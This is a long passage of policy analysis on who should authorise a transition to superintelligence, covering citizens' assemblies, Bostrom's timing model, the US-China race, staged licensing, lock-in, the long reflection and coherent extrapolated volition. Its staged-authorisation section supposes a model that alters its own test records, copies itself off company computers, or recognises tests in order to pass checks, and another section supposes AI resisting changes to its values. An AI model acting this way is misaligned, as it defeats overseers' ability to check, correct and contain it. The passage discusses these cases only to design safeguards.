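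A close vote in such an assembly would be weak evidence of what most people in the world want. With 100 members, chance alone can move the result by about 10 percentage points either way, so a vote of 55 to 45 is compatible with a world majority on either side. With 40 members, the figure is about 15 points. A vote of 80 to 20 would be much more informative, if the organisers had chosen the experts fairly.

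Xiyue (2026) finds citizens' assemblies appealing but argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that a general belief in public deliberation does not settle which AI questions suit them. An assembly's members could judge whether a risk was worth taking but not how large it was, like the lawyer whom Compton left out of his decision on the first nuclear reactor. They would have to rely on experts for that estimate, and the experts disagree.

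### Cambridge, 1976–77

In the 1970s, Cambridge, Massachusetts, let a lay board judge recombinant DNA research, a new and possibly dangerous field that joins genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared that it could create new germs, and in 1974 leading biologists agreed to postpone certain experiments. When Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier work in Cambridge in 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings. That July, the city council asked for a three-month halt to the more dangerous experiments, and it later extended the halt.

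The city manager appointed a review board of residents, including an engineer, a doctor, a nurse who was also a nun, and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. None of them worked on recombinant DNA. They met for about four months, questioned scientists on both sides and visited laboratories. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with more safeguards than the federal guidelines required. The council wrote the board's main recommendations into law the next month.

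The board shows that people without specialist training can learn enough in a few months to set sensible conditions on research, and that public control need not end in a ban. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. But the city manager picked the members rather than drawing them at random from residents, and a different group might have reached a different answer.

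Cambridge had advantages that a global decision on superintelligence would lack. The city had about 100,000 people and clear authority over laboratories within its limits. Scientists could continue safer experiments during the halt, and a seven-month delay did not risk giving a rival lasting power over everyone else. The council could also change its law if the board proved wrong. In a worldwide AI race, a board in one city could at most make developers move their work elsewhere.

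### The UN declaration on human cloning, 2005

The United Nations once tried to settle a similar question for the whole world. Almost every government opposed cloning human babies, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty to ban it. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to forbid cloning human embryos for medical research too, but Britain, China and others refused. In 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter, and governments later gave up on a treaty.

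In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a declaration that calls on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Of the 191 members, 84 (44%) voted for it, 34 voted against, 37 abstained and the rest did not vote. China and India both voted no, and together they had more people than all 84 countries in favour. The declaration was not binding, and Britain went on licensing research on cloned embryos.

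Governments agreed on one part but tied it to another on which they disagreed, so neither became binding. Campaigners could repeat this mistake by insisting that a treaty against superintelligence also forbid milder kinds of AI-assisted research. They could avoid it by asking governments to vote on each ban separately.

Cloning was an easier case than AI, partly because a country that allowed it gained no military advantage and put nobody abroad in danger. Governments that wanted a ban could pass one at home and ignore what other countries did. If the vote had been about superintelligence, the 34 countries that voted no could have endangered the 84 that voted yes.

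## The case against waiting for permission

A worldwide decision on superintelligence would take years, and nobody has begun to organise one. Some people think developers should proceed without it. They argue that people would die because of the delay, that a rival would go ahead anyway, that a ban would also lack people's consent, or that change will be so gradual that there is nothing to decide.

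### Delay costs lives

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and that preventing AI that could have saved people is a form of murder. StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2026) uses United Nations projections to estimate 63.63 million deaths in 2026, about 0.77% of the world's 8.3 billion people. If superintelligence would prevent all deaths, each year without it would mean about that many preventable deaths.

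Waiting can also save lives, if researchers use the time to make AI safer. Let p be the risk that launching superintelligence now kills everyone, p′ the risk after a year's wait, and d the share of people who die during that year. Someone alive today survives with probability 1 − p if the launch happens now and (1 − d)(1 − p′) if it happens in a year. Waiting is better when

p − p′ > d(1 − p′).

If the risk is 10% now, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 9.3%. If the risk is under 0.77%, a year's delay isn't worthwhile even if it eliminates the risk.

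The result depends on whose deaths count and on what AI could do. The table's death rates for Europe and Africa come from *All countries* (2026), a set of estimates by INED, the French demographic institute.

| Assumption | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent all deaths | 0.77 percentage points |
| AI would prevent half of them | 0.38 |
| AI would give everyone ten more years, on top of an average of 40 | 0.15 |
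| All deaths, for the average European | 1.14 |
| All deaths, for the average African | 0.75 |
| All deaths, for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country | about 0.07 |
| All deaths, for an 80-year-old in a rich country | about 5 |

Africans die younger than Europeans on average, but a smaller share of them die each year because Africa's population is so young. Annual death rates differ much more between age groups. If a year's delay cut the risk by one percentage point, a 20-year-old should want to wait and an 80-year-old should not.

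Slow drug trials don't change these figures much. If cures arrive ten years after superintelligence, delaying superintelligence by a year still delays the cures by a year.

The best reply is that a ban on superintelligence would leave other AI in use, so only the lives that this other AI could not save count against the ban. If AI systems built to find drugs could prevent a third of all deaths, the first figure in the table would fall by a third. An extra year or two could also greatly reduce the risk, in Amodei's view. If two years halved a 10% risk, each year would cut it by 2.5 percentage points on average, more than three times what the calculation requires. But that is his judgement, and nobody has measured how much a year of research reduces the risk.

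### Bostrom's calculation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped describe the unilateralist's curse, gives the most detailed version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die of the disease. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

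Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. An immediate launch that kills everyone with probability x therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. These figures compare launching now with never launching, so they don't show that anyone should accept such a risk when waiting could reduce it.

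For that choice, Bostrom supposes that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Let r be the rate at which the risk falls, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after it. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

He sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which is more than three times the actual death rate. This follows from treating people as equally likely to die in every year of their lives, when in fact most deaths come late. The choice makes a big difference:

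| Risk of launching now | Yearly cut in that risk | Best delay with 2.5% dying each year | Best delay with 0.77% dying each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | a tenth | None | 4.6 years |
| 20% | a hundredth | None | None |
| 20% | a tenth | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | half | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 50% | a tenth | 9 years | 20 years |

The last column somewhat overstates the longer delays, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Still, with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, a more realistic death rate lengthens the delay from months to about a decade. In the second row, waiting achieves so little that both versions favour an immediate launch.

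In his fuller models, Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system in front of them, so he suggests moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan requires somebody to be able to stop at that point. If AI is already doing the research by then, each new generation of systems may take only weeks, and developers will be under the greatest pressure to continue. Bostrom says that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

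In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper for leaving out consent. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, nor does Bostrom have one to support the opposite view. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" instead.

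The comparison with surgery has the same weakness, since a heart patient decides only for herself. Better knowledge of medicine and AI could settle how likely the transformation is to succeed, but whether the gains to the old and sick justify a risk to the young and well would still be a question of values.

### If future generations count

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who are already alive. He had planned to include future generations but left that for later work, which he says in the paper's online post "might never get done". Including them would make delay much easier to justify. Suppose ten people will live in the future for every person alive now, provided humanity survives. Extinction would then mean the loss of eleven times as many lives, and the cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay would fall from 0.77 percentage points to 0.07. With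 a thousand future people for every living one, it would fall below 0.001 percentage points.

Waiting carries its own risk, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs AI's risk against these background dangers. If dangers such as war and pandemics have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and superintelligence would remove them, a year's delay has to cut AI's risk by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, which is worrying if a few executives make the decision.

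Some philosophers think nobody is harmed by never being born, so they would leave future people out of the calculation. Bostrom does not commit to that view. When a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems, Bostrom replied that concern for existing people could be one part of a more complex view.

### A rival would go ahead

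In November, Amodei called a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He has since explained that he opposes a pause by the United States alone. On 6 December he wrote that he would support "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). He thought such a pause was very unlikely, especially one that lasted, but wrote that "we should try". AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he considers a global slowdown more realistic, in which democracies would hold China back with export controls and better security, and China's leaders would limit AI because it threatens the Communist Party.

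Amodei and many supporters of a pause therefore agree that a global pause would be good, and disagree mainly about whether it could happen. President Trump rejects a pause because he thinks it would give China an advantage. Leavy (2026) objects even to Amodei's milder plan in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

In September, Amodei argued that democracies can afford to slow down only by the length of their lead. If China got ahead, he wrote, its projects would take risks that American companies avoid, and even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of the argument "more asserted than demonstrated". It depends on several claims about China and about AI:

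- Chinese developers are close enough to overtake American ones during a pause.
- They would keep going, and their government would let them.
- They could do so without American models to learn from.
- A lead in AI would give China lasting power over other countries.
- The AI would obey the people who built it.

### How close China is, and what it wants

The first claim is true of a long pause. In late 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer, the Tsinghua CISS opinion piece *Beyond the AI race* (2026) reported a growing perception that China is no longer merely catching up. But Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) described the race as still in its early stages.

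The US also has about ten times as much compute as China, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which estimates that the safety rules people have proposed would reduce that advantage by 1 or 2%. The US would still have about 9.8 times China's compute. So the rivalry is a poor argument against testing and inspections, though this reasoning doesn't extend to a pause of several years.

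American models may also help Chinese developers, who can train their own models on a strong model's answers. The AI Futures Project therefore expects a slowdown in the US to slow China too. mtslive, in *America First*, finds this plausible but calls it speculation. If China were six months behind and advanced at half its usual speed without new American models, it would need a year instead of six months to catch up with an American developer that had stopped.

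Observers disagree about whether China is trying to build superintelligence. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of a two-way race to AGI powerful but misleading. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also says Chinese developers are mostly pursuing other goals, with exceptions such as the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba. Kyle Chan likewise told a US House committee in written testimony that China's policymakers and industry as a whole were running several different races. But Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the Chinese state now regards AGI as attainable and necessary. It quotes Alibaba's chief executive calling artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

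China's official statements don't settle whether it would agree to a pause. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, a foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). On 8 December the ministry said it wanted a global framework that would keep AI "safe, reliable and under control", but it neither accepted nor ruled out a pause. China's intentions could also change if its leaders thought the US was about to build superintelligence. Bauschard cites a 2025 report warning that they might then move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI.

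Bauschard points out that a lasting advantage takes more than a better model, since producing drones also requires factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that authoritarian rule at home does not by itself make a country a threat to others. That is true, but any state with overwhelming power would be dangerous, and it would be especially hard to restrain if voters could not remove its government.

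The claim about obedience is the weakest of the five. Amodei himself says that Chinese projects would risk building misaligned AI, which China could not use to dominate other countries. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the US would still control such a powerful AI either. Building superintelligence first would not be a victory if nobody can control it.

Even if a rival would probably go ahead, stopping can reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose an American launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If the US stops, there is a 60% chance that China goes ahead instead, with a 15% risk. The total risk after stopping is

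0.6 × 15% = 9%,

slightly less than before. The price is a greater chance of a world dominated by China. Somebody who considers that almost as bad as extinction would not stop, while somebody who thinks people could recover from it might. The numbers in such a calculation are questions of fact, but the comparison between the two outcomes is one of values.

The argument supports negotiation more than it supports going ahead. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the US and China limit the gigawatts of new data centres they build, which inspectors could check more easily than what the chips are doing. AI Impacts, a research group, asks what prevents the heads of the leading companies, who say that AI endangers humanity, from working out a mutual pause. They would face obstacles, including antitrust law and two suspicious governments. But if neither side makes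 an offer, each can keep citing the other's refusal indefinitely.

### Nobody agreed to a ban either

If it is wrong to impose superintelligence on people without their consent, it may also be wrong to ban it without their consent. A woman with a fatal disease might accept the risk for a chance at a cure, and a ban would take away that chance without asking her. An international ban could also be unfair to some countries. If the US and China controlled both the world's chips and the decision to lift the ban, they could keep everyone else from developing the technology, then build it themselves when it suited them.

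The usual reply is that humanity can still choose a transition after a delay but cannot undo one. If you stop a friend from signing an irrevocable contract today, she can still sign it next week, but if you sign it for her, she is bound for life. A ban also mainly forbids developers to endanger others, and people do not normally need the consent of everyone who might benefit from a dangerous project to stop it.

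This reply is right about humanity as a whole, but not about every person. Ten years of delay would be irreversible for the more than 600 million people who died in the meantime, some of whom superintelligence might have saved. A delay can also become permanent. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, because they may say "not today" each time the launch date arrives. If they are always fairly young and healthy, they will always have reason to wait, even though the old and sick would choose differently. Bostrom also fears that the inspectors and police needed to enforce a worldwide ban could push the world towards totalitarian rule.

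A short delay therefore needs less justification than an irreversible transition, but the case for a delay has to get stronger as the delay gets longer and its enforcement gets harsher. A legislature that makes its own companies wait 90 days needs little more than its ordinary authority. A few powers that ban research everywhere for decades, and bomb the data centres of countries that never agreed, need something much closer to the worldwide authorisation they demand from developers. The danger of domination by a few doesn't excuse them from getting that authorisation, because whoever built superintelligence first could also stop everyone else from building it.

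The dispute is partly about facts, such as whether governments would lift a ban once AI was safe, and partly about values. People who think failing to prevent a death is as bad as causing one will judge a ban much more harshly than people who don't.

### Markets and gradual change

One can also reject the demand for permission by arguing that people already give it through what they buy. Andreessen comes close to this when he argues that free markets are the best way to organise a technological economy. Amodei relies on markets too, though he does not think they make regulation unnecessary. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few have done this, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice.

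Markets can reward safety when buyers or employees care about it, but they don't charge customers for risks to everyone else. Suppose a billion people subscribe to an AI service, and each subscription adds one in ten billion to the chance of human extinction. A subscriber faces far less extra danger than on a short car journey, so subscribing makes sense. But together the subscriptions raise the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points. Since each subscription endangers 8.3 billion people, it causes 0.83 expected deaths.

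Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that regulation also shapes market incentives, and that a few lightly regulated companies racing for customers and investors are "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". These companies' success under today's rules can't show that the public approves of those rules.

Others think there will be no single transition to approve. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions are slow to adopt new technology. Bostrom also says superintelligence may arrive through many small advances and deployments rather than one launch. He models a single launch because it makes the trade-offs easier to see.

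This is mostly a disagreement about facts, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which is an acceleration but not an explosion. If change stays slow enough for people to correct mistakes, ordinary laws and elections may be enough without a world vote.

But small steps can add up to a large risk that nobody would have accepted all at once. If ten successive models each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total is

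1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

A regulator that allowed any model with a risk below 2% would approve all ten models. Gradual change would at least give people time to notice the total risk and make more than one decision about it.

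## Authorising in stages and avoiding lock-in

A regulator that approves ten models one by one, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe, could keep the total risk down by setting a limit for the whole series. If the limit is 2%, the first two models use it up, and the regulator must decide whether to accept more risk before approving a third. Staged authorisation extends this idea. A body entitled to decide permits one step, examines the result and decides again before the next. Each permission expires unless the body renews it.

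### Permissions that run out

Medicines go through similar stages before they reach the market. A company tries a new drug on a few volunteers, then on larger groups, and a regulator can stop the trials at each stage. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recommends a sequence like this for AI, in which a developer would have to make the case for a model's safety before starting to develop it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) describes authorisation as "a continuing state, not a one-time approval", which regulators could withdraw after a serious incident or if the system changed beyond what they had approved. The limit on changes matters most for recursive self-improvement, because its purpose is to change the system.

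A permission should also expire when the evidence behind it does. Under *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, a renewed permission must end by the date its first piece of evidence expires. If a test of the shutdown procedure is valid until March, the permission ends in March at the latest. The framework also requires staff to escalate when there are more warnings than reviewers can handle, because "an unreviewed signal is not a monitored signal". A company whose employee approves 480 results a day would probably break that rule.

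A permission should end after a set number of AI generations as well as on a set date, because a date alone doesn't work for a process that speeds up. If each generation takes three months and doubles capability, a six-month permission allows a fourfold gain. If the generation time falls to two weeks, the same permission allows 13 generations and a gain of about 8,000-fold.

The main advantage of an expiry date is that it shifts the burden from the regulator to the company. To revoke a licence with no expiry date, a regulator has to find a fault and perhaps defend its decision in court. When a licence expires, the company has to show why it should be renewed, and the licensed work stops if the regulator is deadlocked. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would refuse to carry out very large training runs without a current licence. But whoever issued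 the licences could end up able to shut down other people's computers remotely. The designers could limit that power by letting the chips always perform a basic set of safe tasks.

### From automated research to superintelligence in five steps

Suppose a public authority supervises one company that wants to go all the way to superintelligence.

| Step | What the company may do | Evidence it needs first | What people can still undo |
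|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automated experiments | Let AI design and run experiments on small models | Reviewers catch at least 18 of 20 planted faults | Nearly everything, since staff can take the work back |
| 2. One successor | Let AI train one better model in a closed data centre | Outside evaluators get the same test results; hired hackers fail to steal the current model | Staff can delete the new model but can't forget how they built it |
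| 3. A short loop | Let AI build three generations, each taking at least three months | Evaluators correctly predicted how the successor would behave; a surprise shutdown worked | Staff can stop the loop, but may no longer understand the research well enough to continue it |
| 4. Work outside the company | Offer the best model to hospitals and industry, on the company's own computers | People who did not build the model can explain how it differs from earlier ones | Customers can go back while they still have the skills and equipment |
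| 5. Superintelligence | Build a system far better than the best humans | Customers have managed without AI for a week; scientists broadly agree that people can control the system; a body with a worldwide mandate has said yes | Possibly nothing |

Suppose the evaluators predict during step 2 that the new model will never alter its own test records, but it alters them in 3 of 1,000 trials. The authority refuses step 3. The company may continue with step 1, so it still has useful automated research while its engineers look for the cause. Under *R-BED*, a different team would have to check the repair. The company can apply again after a delay of some months.

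Governments also need to know whether they could still intervene after each step. *The Closing Window* (2026) defines preserving the option to restrain AI as ensuring that governments "retain the capacity to impose sufficient restrictions" if they conclude that further development is too dangerous. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, they would have to monitor every cluster of chips able to run it, including small ones. Even a model that has never left its data centre could therefore make the next restriction much harder to enforce, because somebody might steal it.

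### Where the scheme breaks down

Staged authorisation assumes that people can go back if a step goes wrong. Suppose the checks before steps 2, 3, 4 and 5 each have a 70% chance of exposing a fatal flaw, independently of one another. The chance that the flaw gets past all four is

0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%.

Suppose that a model built in step 3 copies itself to computers outside the company. Only the checks before steps 2 and 3 could have prevented this, and the chance that both miss the flaw is 0.3², or 9%. If nobody notices the copies, the authority may keep holding hearings about steps 4 and 5 even though its decisions no longer make any difference. The 9% is an underestimate, because a model that recognises tests could pass every check.

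The authority can't rely on knowing in advance which step is irreversible. It could require people to practise reversing each step, and treat any step they have not managed to reverse as if it were step 5. It would then demand a worldwide mandate earlier, perhaps at step 3, and the company would object that its short loop was only research. The authority would have to insist anyway, since a worldwide vote after the model had escaped would be useless.

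In *Idea* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher who works on the long-term future, proposes building one such decision into the process. When a panel of experts confirmed that AI had reached an agreed threshold, the US would pause frontier development for a month and call a global convention. MacAskill wants the threshold early enough to avoid catastrophe but late enough for advanced AI to help the delegates deliberate. There may be no such moment, because an AI that can help write a constitution for the world may already be able to speed up its own development beyond human control. A month would also be very short for such negotiations.

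### How lock-in could happen

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as one group's rule or values, that nobody can change any more. The nonprofit Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* says the arrival of AGI will probably be a key moment for lock-in. People might be happy with a locked-in arrangement at first and discover its faults a century later, when they can no longer correct them.

Values could become fixed in AI systems if developers train a model to follow certain principles and that model helps train its successors. If each model passes the principles on and resists changes to them, the moral views of a few people in the 2020s could guide decisions for centuries. Human opinion changes partly because people die and their grandchildren disagree with them, but software can run indefinitely. In an interview reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill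 notes that Aristotle defended slavery even though he was extremely clever and cared deeply about ethics. An AI trained by the wisest people of Aristotle's time would have defended slavery too.

Power could also stay with a few people permanently. AI could help them seize it in a coup, but they would still have to keep it. Dictators have lost power when they died or when another country defeated them. But AI officials could carry out a dead ruler's instructions, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticises MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in while neglecting institutions, and recommends studying those that prevent empire and protect lasting cultural diversity.

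Dependence on AI can become irreversible within a working lifetime. Suppose a country stops training air traffic controllers because AI does the job better. If careers last 40 years, half the people who know the work will have retired after 20 years, and all of them after 40. By then there may be so many flights that no human team could manage them. Expiry dates on permissions do little to prevent this. Britain's income tax expires every April unless Parliament renews it, and Parliament always does, because the government could not function without the money. A permission is permanent in practice if letting it lapse would do too much harm, so the authority in the five-step example would have to make sure that customers could do without the AI.

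The safeguards can also become locked in. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, as one way to keep options open. This is sensible, but governments can later remove an end date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

### The long reflection

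Avoiding lock-in still leaves the question of what humanity should eventually aim for. Toby Ord, who worked out the mathematics of generation times, and MacAskill have both argued for postponing it. Their plan, the long reflection, has three stages:

1. Humanity reaches existential security, which means that it has brought the risk of extinction and similar disasters close to zero and has lasting protection against them.
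2. People take a very long time to work out what is valuable, and avoid irreversible choices such as how to settle other star systems.
3. They act on what they have concluded.

Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that the second stage could last for centuries. He imagines a voluntary public conversation about questions such as whether humanity should have one future or many. MacAskill has suggested 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, a tiny part of a future that could last billions of years. AI systems would offer arguments, but people would judge those arguments, at least at first. MacAskill thinks that telling obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do".

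This plan can contribute only so much to a decision about a singularity, because the transition would come first. MacAskill expects people to have vastly greater intelligence and technology by the time the reflection starts. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues for something closer to the reverse order, because people are currently too bad at philosophy and long-term strategy to build powerful AI. MacAskill has since made his goal more general. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) calls for a "waystation", a society with little risk of catastrophe and many futures still open to it, and the long reflection is only one possible version of that society.

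The best-known criticism of the long reflection is the economist Robin Hanson's *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). According to the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he points out that many small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People might also get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep the regime in place, perhaps forever, causing the lock-in that the reflection was meant to avoid.

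One reader replied that the long reflection could allow changes that are extremely hard to reverse, and forbid only those impossible to reverse even in principle. Another commenter objected that reversibility depends on how much effort and resources people will put into undoing a change, and that perhaps only extinction is irreversible if they will do whatever it takes. The narrower version is still much better than a general freeze. Governments could forbid a few specific acts, such as launching spacecraft that copy themselves or giving an AI system control that nobody can take back, and leave everything else unrestricted. They would have to argue about borderline cases, as they do with any law.

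Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, worries instead that the long reflection would work best when it is least needed. If thoughtful people who are willing to change their minds control the future, humanity has already avoided most of the bad outcomes.

Neither Ord nor MacAskill has named a body to run it. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) accuses MacAskill of presuming to act as humanity's legislator without authority or consent. His answer, in Robert Wiblin's summary of a later interview, is to fix a process of deliberation that leaves room for experiments instead of fixing an outcome, and he compares this to the US Constitutional Convention. The Convention also shows how hard it is to fix a process without fixing outcomes. Enslaved people had no delegates there in 1787, and the delegates barred Congress from ending the import of slaves before 1808 and barred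 anyone from amending that clause in the meantime. A global process would need to represent everyone from the start, because those who write the rules can use them to protect their own interests.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed giving the question of ultimate aims to the AI itself. His starting point is a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Somebody who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred said but not what he wanted. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applies this to all of humanity:

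1. An AI builds a model of each living person's mind, in as much detail as it needs.
2. It works out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had "grown up farther together".
3. It acts where these improved wishes agree. If they are too chaotic to predict, it calls a programmer or shuts itself down safely.

A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so agreement is not decided by simple majority. Yudkowsky first wanted rules that made it easier for people's improved wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. He then removed these rules from the starting design because they might make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct. The AI would first find out what humanity wants to replace it with, which could be a legislature, another AI or nothing.

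A critic quoted in the essay was uncomfortable because the AI could coerce people who wanted only to be left alone. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. But he refused to write a list of rights into the AI, since a programmer who did so would impose a personal morality on everyone, and he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He also argued that a collective system can later turn itself into one based on individual choice, but not the reverse. That change would need the majority's consent, however, and the 80% could refuse it after disenfranchising the others.

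The improved wishes in this procedure are a form of hypothetical consent. A real person may reject them, so they would not give the AI anyone's permission. Yudkowsky says that in ordinary life, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He holds the AI to a different standard because it could predict people far better than a friend can, but he accepts that its conclusions would have "no moral authority".

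Under Yudkowsky's plan, the programmers would run the AI at first, with the right to stop it but not to steer it towards the results they preferred: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They might also appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. After that, they would set the AI irrevocably in motion. However open its aims were, the plan would lead to one final decision, possibly made by one person for everybody. Under staged authorisation, that decision would belong to the body with the worldwide mandate.

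Nobody knows how to build such an AI. In *Aligned to whom?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares still favour including all living humans because that is the easiest choice for people who disagree to accept. But they call the topic mostly a distraction, since developers can't yet give an AI any particular goal, and they urge governments to halt development first.

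### Could a community stay outside?

Even after a fair worldwide vote, some communities would want no part in a singularity. A right to opt out could protect them from having to use AI and, to some extent, from its effects on their way of life, but it could not protect them from extinction. Offering them this right is therefore no substitute for asking them beforehand.

Some communities already live partly outside modern society. The Amish in the United States avoid many technologies, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. India forbids outsiders to come within about nine kilometres of North Sentinel Island, whose people have violently rejected contact. These arrangements work because a much stronger state chooses to respect them. After a singularity, people who had refused to take part would depend in the same way on whoever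 controlled the AI, or on the AI itself.

Communities that stay outside the transformation would also need protection from the market. Suppose they have 1% of the world's income, and everyone else's income doubles every year for ten years. The communities produce as much as before, but their share falls to about 0.001%. Others could easily outbid them for land, water or fuel, so a right to stay outside would have to include resources that nobody could buy or take from them. Other countries would owe them these resources as compensation, not charity, because the communities had refused the change.

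Children complicate the right. A community may refuse a new medicine for its adults, but it is much harder to defend letting a child die of a disease that people a few kilometres away can cure. Children would at least need to know about life outside and be free to leave when they grew up. People who had joined the transition should also be free to return. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* notes that empires have found it harder to tyrannise people who could flee to the hills, so having somewhere to go could also help protect those who had accepted AI.

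Such a right could be effective only if somebody secured it before the transition, while the people refusing AI still had bargaining power. The authority in the five-step example could make this right a condition of step 4. If a community that had declined AI could no longer get food, medical care or a court hearing without using it, the authority would not renew the permission until the company and the government had fixed the problem.
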